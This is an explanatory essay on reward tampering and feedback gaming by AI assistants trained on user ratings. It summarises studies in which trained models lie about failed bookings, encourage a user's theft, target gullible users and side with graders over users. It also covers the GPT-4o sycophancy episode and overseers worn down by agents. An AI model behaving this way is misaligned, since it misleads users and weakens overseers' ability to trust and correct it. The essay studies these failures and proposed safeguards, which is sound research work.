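Designers can instead leave beliefs unprotected and keep the assistant from benefiting when it changes them. They could let people use one version of the assistant and save their feedback to train a new version from scratch. The old version can inform its users freely, but it gains nothing by making them rate more generously, because it never trains on their later ratings. But the new version does learn from people whose beliefs the old one has changed. It also learns which messages earned high ratings, including any that misled the people who rated them.

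## Assistants trained on their users' ratings

Companies that run chat assistants already save their users' ratings, mostly as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The clicks cost nothing to collect, and a highly rated assistant is good for business. Training on these ratings can go wrong even without tampering, because people sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer that misleads or harms them.

### Four situations with simulated users

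*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model would learn from such ratings by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with ordinary safety training, on feedback from simulated users. In most settings, another copy of Llama played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers labeled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization to make replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. They repeated the cycle with the updated model and new simulated users until ratings stopped rising.

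| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do | Why the ratings rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as though nothing had happened | The user doesn't know about the failure |
| Therapy | The user wants to go on with a harmful habit | Encourage it | The user wants encouragement |
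| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as gambling | Leave out the drawbacks | The user tries it, enjoys it at first and rates later replies higher |
| Politics | The user's question reveals their opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion | The user likes agreement |

Before training, the model behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. It learned the behaviour in the table within a few rounds of training. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit asked for permission to take medication from work, sell it and replace it after a win. The trained model called her plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice.

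Every rating reached the learning algorithm intact, so a more secure approval channel would have changed nothing. Protecting the users' preferences wouldn't have helped much either. The pharmacist wanted encouragement before the conversation began, so a system that scored its replies by her original preferences would still have encouraged her. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming". An earlier term for manipulating users into giving better feedback is "feedback tampering", but they reserve it for deeper, more lasting changes to a person, such as changes in values.

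A short horizon like MONA's could help in the advice setting, where the benefit comes from later ratings. It couldn't help in the therapy and politics settings, where the model sent only one reply, or in the booking setting, where a lie earns a high rating immediately. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training was too unstable for them to tell whether a longer horizon makes manipulation worse.

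### Finding the users who can be manipulated

Many people in a therapy-like conversation would rate a hard truth more highly than bad advice, so the researchers mixed two kinds of user. "Gameable" users, whose profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. The rest were described as independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while treating almost everyone else properly. This is expected of a model trained to maximise ratings, because the two groups reward different replies.

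The model learned to target gameable users even when nothing described them as gullible. In one variation, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful. In another variation, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart as they talked. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others, so its mistakes in telling them apart harmed people who would have preferred good advice.

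Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem. Even when all users in training were gameable, the trained model often scored about the same as the original. When 2% of users in the therapy setting were gameable, the two models' scores did not differ.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first, mixing safety examples into the training data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the data. A developer who relied on the benchmarks would have thought the remedy was working.

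The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced harmful behaviour but didn't eliminate it. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter could see that the booking had failed, and its instructions explained that the user couldn't, but it still let these conversations through. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the bad conversations, but the assistant learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

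Developers may not catch this by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers let a trained model reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, built a related test in which simulated users asked whether a delusional idea was true. The test rewarded agreement if a summary of past conversations showed that the user trusted AI, and a sensible answer if it showed scepticism. A newer model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, learned to treat the two groups differently, but its reasoning rarely mentioned why.

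Biddulph and Carroll then left the model unchanged and had other models improve its written instructions to earn the same reward. These instructions described the strategy openly, and deleting those passages made the model agree with delusions less often. This makes a bad incentive easier to find, though the model that deleted the passages had been told which behaviour to look for.

All of this happened in simulation. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a booking tool that always fails and an environment where harmful choices lead to good experiences are both unrealistic. Their experiments show that models learn these strategies through ordinary training when ratings reward them, and results were similar with Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. But the experiments can't show how many real people give such ratings. For evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues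 cite a user study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead the people who check their answers.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

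OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the users' clicks probably amplified the shift because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI gave no figures for the weights and reported no test of the clicks alone, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

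Before launch, the model generally scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they didn't flag sycophancy, and none of the tests required for launch measured it. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' impressions because of the users' approval.

The user trial measured clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model, so it relied on much the same short-term judgment as the new reward signal. If people like agreeable answers when they first read them, a model trained to give those answers will do well in such a trial. The expert testers were useful because they instead judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended.

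The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew that the model was misbehaving, and late that night the company changed its system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Securing the signal wouldn't have prevented this, because the problem could arise even if every click was genuine, and the company itself had changed the reward rule. Current-reward-function optimization can't stop developers from choosing a worse rule. The update also didn't have to change what users wanted, because many of them liked agreeable answers in the moment. The episode is evidence from deployment that ratings can favour sycophancy, but it doesn't show that the model had learned to change the people who rated it.

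OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. Earlier that week, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help, because people may come to regret following bad advice. But training on later satisfaction would restore the multi-step incentive that MONA removes. OpenAI could avoid much of this risk by using long-term satisfaction only to check finished models.

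### How people rate conversations that may harm them

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, the team had Claude models classify the conversations and summarise the patterns. On a test set, more than 95% of the classifications were within one severity level of a human rating.

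They looked for three ways an assistant might leave people with less control over their own lives. It might distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's value judgments with its own, or take over personal decisions and actions. The first two roughly match the beliefs and standards that make up a person's judgment. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone values or goes on to do, the researchers mostly measured the potential for such harm.

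About 0.076% of conversations, or one in 1,300, had severe potential to distort beliefs. The researchers calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer. Moderate and severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. The researchers also found signs of harm that had already occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, a user had taken an action that seemed to conflict with their own values.

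Claude usually agreed with something the user already suspected, and seldom invented the false belief itself. In some conversations, users described ordinary events as signs that relatives or colleagues were spying on them. Claude confirmed this, and they returned with more elaborate suspicions. Unlike the models in the 2026 persuasion studies, Claude had not been instructed to persuade these users, so this is evidence of unintended influence. But there was no comparison group, and some of the users might have reached the same beliefs alone.

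The researchers also studied more than 500,000 other conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

Among conversations with signs of actual harm, those in which users had adopted false beliefs still received above-average ratings, but those in which users' actions or judgments had conflicted with their values were rated well below average. Sharma and colleagues attribute the low ratings to users' regret, which was often how they had identified these cases. For instance, some people sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had written, then told Claude that the words hadn't felt like their own.

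Ratings can reward harm instead of correcting it when the user hasn't noticed the harm. A user who regrets sending a message may click thumbs-down, but a user who now believes in a conspiracy may click thumbs-up because the assistant confirmed it. Protecting the log of clicks would preserve both ratings.

The evidence is limited because people choose which conversations to rate, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. The study also doesn't show that training on ratings caused the behaviour. Potential harm became more common in the rated conversations over the year, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was due to new models, different users or greater willingness to discuss personal problems.

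The researchers did test a preference model, a reward model that predicts which answers people will prefer. They wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful answers, such as requests to confirm a dubious claim, and generated 32 answers to each. Anthropic had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but using it to select answers barely changed the share of harmful ones. The model was therefore less biased towards harmful answers than the thumbs-up clicks would suggest, but it didn't select against them either. The prompts were artificial and the classification of answers was noisy, so the result is only a rough guide to real training.

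### Overseers who stop looking

The people in these cases mostly approved of answers they liked, but people may also approve because they are tired. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising AI agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. An agent that carries out long tasks keeps asking its user for permission. The user has to follow its plan, check its work and foresee what might go wrong, often faster than anyone can read. After enough requests, many users stop paying close attention and approve anyway.

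They argue that training can turn this into a feedback loop:

1. A tired user approves plans without examining them.
2. The developer counts the approvals as successes and trains on them.
3. The agent learns to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
4. The user examines these even less, and the loop continues.

This can happen without anyone intending it whenever a developer rewards approval as a stand-in for carefully checked work. In the paper's terms, the human rater becomes the exploitable part of the reward channel. Securing the rest of the channel doesn't help, because the log will correctly record an approval even if the rater gave it carelessly.

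Mitchell and colleagues cite studies for the claim that attention and skill decline. For example, experienced programmers supervising coding agents tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. They argue for the later steps, in which training reinforces careless approval, but cite no experiment that tested the whole loop. The simulations by Williams and colleagues make those steps more plausible, because a model that can learn to exploit people who like red could perhaps learn to recognise tired people too.

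Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, the first being that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that people evaluate the results a search engine returns, but have to authorise an agent's actions as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. These are good reasons not to count on adaptation, but they don't show that people can't adapt. Some of the evidence for a decline in thinking skills comes from users' own reports or early studies, and it can't yet show how long the effect lasts.

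The second objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. The paper agrees that these are necessary, but no interface can fully make up for a shift that is too long. Reading an explanation takes attention, which tired people lack, and explanations can be wrong or make people trust the system too much.

The third objection is that training on human preferences will eventually align AI well enough to make human oversight unnecessary. They reply that this training depends on the same human judgment as oversight does. If tired raters prefer fluent, agreeable answers, training on their preferences will produce more such answers. They would accept preference training as part of the solution if developers checked approvals against an independent measure of how well people were overseeing the system.

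One way to get such a measure is to plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many the user catches. Other proposals include breaks, rotating tasks and having people write down their own decision before they see the agent's. Developers could also check whether an agent's summaries become easier to skim as its user tires. These steps strengthen the user's judgment but don't remove the agent's incentive to exploit it. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that monitoring how carefully people review is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems designed to keep them from relying on AI too much.

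Decoupled approval wouldn't fully cancel the effect of tiredness, because the tired users in this argument are especially lenient about plans that sound fluent and confident.

### Whose side a trained model takes

A model that does what its users and developers want can earn the same rewards in training as one that does whatever it thinks will score highly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader, the process that scores its answers.

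The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. For one copy, the documents claimed that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. For the other, the documents claimed the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks. In a summary of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they define the result as

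grader gap = rate(grader wants f, other party wants not-f) − rate(grader wants not-f, other party wants f)

where each rate is how often the model's output has the feature f, here list comprehensions. A model that always sides with the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always sides with the other party has a gap of −100. The method uses documents because a capable model may recognise a statement in its prompt as a test and choose whatever answer it thinks the testers want.

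They applied this to several stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers. The gap changed much less when the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as users and developers. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to the grader in particular.

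Another experiment tested honesty. The model first had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then turned out to need the tool to finish its task. The documents claimed either that the grader rewards finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants finished tasks.

| Version of the model | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finished tasks | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
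|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap between the two versions matters more than the individual rates, because the documents also seem to have made both versions think more about honesty in general. A second test, in which the model could avoid penalties by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

The researchers checked the method on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its tests. On list comprehensions, this version's average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. They also trained models to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified which group each model had learned to please.

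The experiments used real models from a commercial training run, but not a model that the public used. OpenAI's safety training might have reduced the gap, although Højmark and colleagues warn that such training may only teach a reward-seeking model what graders reward in particular situations. The study also treated users and graders as separate parties, so it didn't test assistants trained on their users' clicks. In that case the user is also the grader, and a model that sides with the grader would pursue the click over what the user asked for.

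Securing the signal would not have changed which side these models took, because they did what they believed the grader would reward and didn't interfere with it. A more accurate grader would help during training, because pleasing it would require better work. But even with a perfect grader, a model that has learned to please it may stop behaving well once it believes that nobody is grading its work, a problem that Højmark and colleagues consider serious.

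## One assistant under each form of protection

To compare the designs, this section uses an invented trip assistant that books a flight and then a hotel. It always does honest work on the hotel, which is worth 6 points to the user. It can handle the flight in five ways. The user's rating scale has no maximum.

| Choice | What the assistant does | Worth of the flight | Rating of the flight | Rating of the hotel |
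|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain work | Books a decent flight | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Better work | Books a dearer flight that avoids a likely strike | 8 | 8 if it explains about the strike, 4 if not | 6 |
| Record tampering | Books a poor flight and adds 5 to both recorded ratings | 3 | 3, recorded as 8 | 6, recorded as 11 |
| Grooming | Books a poor flight and talks the user into tastes that any hotel satisfies | 3 | 3 | 13 |
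| Misleading report | Books a poor flight and claims the good ones had sold out | 3 | 9 | 6 |

The next table shows the total that counts as reward for each choice. The last column shows what the two jobs together are really worth to the user.

| What the designers protect | Plain | Better | Tampering | Grooming | Misleading | Highest total | Real worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard training) | 12 | 14 | 19 | 16 | 15 | Tampering | 9 |
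| The reward rule, which reads live ratings | 12 | 14 | 9 | 16 | 15 | Grooming | 9 |
| Approval of the flight alone (decoupled and myopic) | 6 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 9 | Misleading report | 9 |
| The user's beliefs and standards | 12 | 10 | 19 | 9 | 9 | Tampering | 9 |
| The rule, the beliefs and the standards | 12 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 | Plain work | 12 |
| The user's standards, applied to known outcomes | 12 | 14 | 9 | 9 | 9 | Better work | 14 |

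### Where the totals come from

Standard training adds up the recorded ratings, so tampering earns 8 + 11 = 19. With a fixed reward rule that reads each rating as the user gives it, the extra points from tampering disappear and grooming earns the most, 3 + 13 = 16. If the rule instead reads the ratings later from a log that the assistant has edited, tampering still earns 19, so the designers have to secure the log as well.

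Under decoupled approval, the five extra points from tampering go to whichever proposal the user is rating, so on average they cancel out. The short horizon excludes the hotel, so the payoff from grooming doesn't count. The misleading report still earns 9, because the false claim is in the proposal the user reads. The user in this version overlooks both the tampering and the grooming. A more alert user would rate those two proposals below 3, and the misleading one would still come first. Without decoupling, a short-sighted assistant would get 8 for tampering, the same as for the better work and less than the 9 for the misleading report.

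If the designers protect only the user's beliefs and standards, they score everything as though the assistant had said nothing. Grooming and the misleading report score only 9 each. Tampering still scores 19, because it never involved the user. The better work drops to 4 + 6 = 10, because a user who hasn't heard about the strike sees only an expensive flight. If the designers also secure the rule and the log, tampering no longer helps, but plain work outscores better work by 12 to 10.

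The last design judges the flight and hotel the user actually got by the standards they had before the conversation. It is the only design that favours the better flight, and it requires the designers to find out how good the flight was without asking the user.

The assistant can therefore still persuade the user when only the signal is secured, and it can still tamper with the record when only the user is protected. Under each partial protection, at least one shortcut earns more than honest work, so the user gets a poor flight. Four of the six designs leave the user with work worth 9.

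The four results differ more afterwards, because some are easier to notice and correct than others. A company can restore a log from a backup, and a user may find out that the good flights hadn't sold out, but a user whose tastes have changed may see nothing to correct.

Recorded reward is a poor guide to which design is best. Standard training produces 19 points of reward and 9 points of value, while protecting everything produces 12 of each. Farquhar and colleagues similarly describe an agent that leaves a person standing on the path, reaches the ice cream late and earns a low reward. They don't count the low reward as a mistake, because they assumed from the start that the reward left out something they cared about.

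### Separating beliefs from standards

The table shows beliefs and standards protected together, but designers can also protect them separately. Suppose the designers have secured the rule and the log. If they also fix the user's standards and leave beliefs free, the totals are 12, 14, 9, 9 and 15, and the misleading report scores highest by one point. If they fix beliefs and leave standards free, the totals are 12, 10, 9, 16 and 9, and grooming scores highest. Fixing standards does not disadvantage the user in this example, but if beliefs are fixed they miss the better flight, because the explanation no longer earns any points.

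Lang and colleagues define overestimation error as the amount by which work looks better than it is, and underestimation error as the amount by which it looks worse. They call increasing either error misleading and reducing either one informing. The report with the false excuse is misleading because it creates an overestimation error of 9 − 3 = 6. Without an explanation, the better flight has an underestimation error of 8 − 4 = 4, so the honest explanation that removes this error is informing.

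An assistant can also give a user too much information. In an example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs a software package, and a successful installation normally prints nothing. A user who doubts that silence means success gives a higher rating when the assistant prints a long log, even though they dislike reading it. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They prove that if training on what people can see selects a policy that isn't the best over one that is, the selected policy must make its results look better than they are, overjustify, or both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the person. The flight example has no penalty for explanations, so overjustification can't arise there.

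The user could instead protect themselves by being sceptical, giving weight p to what the assistant tells them and weight 1 − p to what they would have thought anyway. Their rating of the better flight is then 4 + 4p, and their rating of the misleading one is 3 + 6p. Plain work needs no explanation and stays at 6. All three ratings are equal at p = 0.5. The misleading report gets the highest rating when p is above 0.5, and plain work does when p is below it. No level of general trust rates the better flight above both alternatives, because a sceptical user discounts the true explanation along with the false one.

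More selective suspicion can work. In Lang and colleagues' simulation of the driver installation, the assistant stopped hiding errors once the simulated user's suspicion of an empty log reached the level the theory predicted.

### Judging by results

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested something close to the last design in the table. They trained shopping chatbots on the preferences of a simulated customer. One chatbot learned from preferences given at the end of the conversation, and the other from preferences given after a simulated outcome had shown whether the purchase met the customer's needs. A separate model can produce that outcome without seeing the conversation, so the chatbot gains nothing by making the purchase sound better than it is.

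The researchers then recruited 200 people online to shop with one chatbot or the other. Each person had an assigned requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about products whose features they couldn't see. A purchase scored −1 if it failed the requirement. Otherwise, its score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0.

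| Chatbot trained on | Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | Average score | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots looked equally good on immediate ratings alone, but shoppers using the first did worse on average than if they had bought nothing.

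This is good evidence that outcomes can correct for misleading reports, but the setting was favourable. The researchers had a table of every product's true features and fixed the shoppers' standards by assigning the requirements. Someone planning a real trip brings their own standards, which the assistant might change. Liang and colleagues also say that longer, more complicated situations will need simulations that adapt as events unfold.

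An assistant's own beliefs about the flight might replace an outside measurement. Everitt and colleagues point out that this can work only if the assistant's observations sometimes reveal whether it has done the task. An assistant that never hears about the trip after booking has little basis for a belief about how it went.

### Which results depend on the numbers

Tampering wins under standard training only because the bonus is large. With a bonus of b points on each rating, tampering totals 9 + 2b, which beats the better work when b is above 2.5 and grooming when b is above 3.5. The misleading report beats the better work whenever it earns more than 8. When beliefs are protected, the user misses out on the better flight only because its unexplained rating, 4, is below the 6 for plain work. If the unexplained flight had been rated 7, the designers could have protected beliefs and still got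 the better work.

The result about scepticism also depends on the scores chosen. If the misleading report could earn at most 8.5, the better flight would rank first for levels of trust between a half and two-thirds. Carroll and colleagues similarly acknowledge that, in their example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, the conflict between his two sets of standards depends on the scores they chose.

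The net gain from grooming is especially sensitive to how long the relationship lasts. In the example, the assistant that grooms loses 5 points on the flight compared with the better work and gains 7 on the hotel. If grooming raised each later rating by only 1 point, the assistant would need at least six later jobs to gain more than it lost.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, works out this trade-off for an assistant that can only give advice. The model tracks how much of a person's behaviour follows the advice rather than what the person wants, but the trade-off has the same form. In each round, the assistant can give its most helpful answer or send a slightly less helpful message that makes the user more reliant on it, and reliant users give higher ratings. In Oberman's numerical example, the first such message lowers approval by 0.1 points immediately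 and raises every later rating by 0.01, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. The total gain is 0.097 over 14 later rounds and 0.102 over 15. The assistant's best policy is therefore to build reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15. A test with short conversations could find no manipulation in a system that has an incentive to manipulate its long-term users.

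Some conclusions don't depend on the exact numbers. Under a design that ignores changes in standards, grooming gets the same total whether the user ends up rating the hotel 13 or 1,300. If the design uses live ratings instead, a high enough inflated rating will always make grooming score higher than honest work.

The design based on known outcomes depends on how well the designers can measure. They would have to overrate the poor flight by more than 5 points, relative to the better one, to rank it higher. A relative error of more than 2 points could put plain work above better work. A crude measurement could therefore rule out the worst choice here without identifying the best, as long as the assistant can't influence the error.

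### The best case for each choice

The variables that are easiest to define and isolate cover the least of the problem. A reward rule is a program the designers can copy, and holding it fixed removes one of the three harmful choices in the example. Standards and beliefs are harder to observe or to separate from each other, and protecting both removes the other two choices. Known outcomes cover all three but are the hardest to obtain. Chess is an exception, because the outcome is easy to measure and is all that matters. But designers mostly turn to human ratings when they can't measure the outcome themselves.

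Freezing beliefs makes the most sense when a system can do its job well without telling the user anything. A music service can do this by playing a song the listener likes, so its designers would lose little by ignoring changes in the listener's political beliefs. The designers of an assistant that has to warn people about strikes would lose much more.

The case for protecting a person's standards is strongest in long relationships, where an assistant has time to benefit from grooming the person and the resulting change in standards may be hard to reverse. Designers still have to decide which standards to use, because a person's present standards can change and designers may infer others incorrectly.

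Holding the user's standards fixed also removes the reward for improving them. Suppose the assistant teaches its user to appreciate something that really is good about the hotel, and the rating rises from 6 to 8. The hotel is still worth 6 by the user's earlier standards. Carroll and colleagues point out that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

Oberman considers two safeguards that don't require a model of the user's standards. One is an outside limit on the assistant's influence, which bounds how much control the user can lose from then on. The other is to end the relationship and start again before reliance has time to produce a net gain for the assistant. A limit leaves the incentive to gain influence in place if the assistant is still below it, and a reset doesn't constrain what happens within a session. Neither undoes decisions the user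 has already made on bad advice. A limit also restricts helpful influence, and a reset discards useful memory. In the model, a reset returns the user's reliance to a set level, but real users will still remember the assistant afterward.

Decoupled approval suits a judge who can understand the proposals but can't secure the equipment or recognise every way of tampering with it. Uesato and colleagues suggest adding a tampering detector, so that training penalises the tampering the detector catches and at least doesn't reward the tampering it misses. They also suggest that developers could use a detector only to decide whether to release a finished system.

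Protecting the reward rule and the record looks weak in the table, because on its own it leaves the user with a poor flight. Its best case is that it makes other protections cheaper. Lang and colleagues mention mixing a few expensive evaluations, based on everything that happened, with many cheap ones based on what people can see. Suppose the designers independently measure a random fraction f of the trip assistant's jobs and replace the recorded ratings for those jobs with their true worth. The better work still earns 14, because its ratings were accurate. The average totals for the other three are:

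- misleading report: 15 − 6f
- grooming: 16 − 7f
- record tampering: 19 − 10f

The better work beats the misleading report once the designers check more than one job in six, grooming once they check more than two in seven, and tampering once they check more than half. If they secure the rule and the log first, checking two in seven is enough to deal with everything that remains. This works only if the assistant can't predict which jobs they will check. The models that Williams and colleagues trained learned to tell which users would reward bad advice, so an assistant might learn to recognise the jobs that nobody checks.
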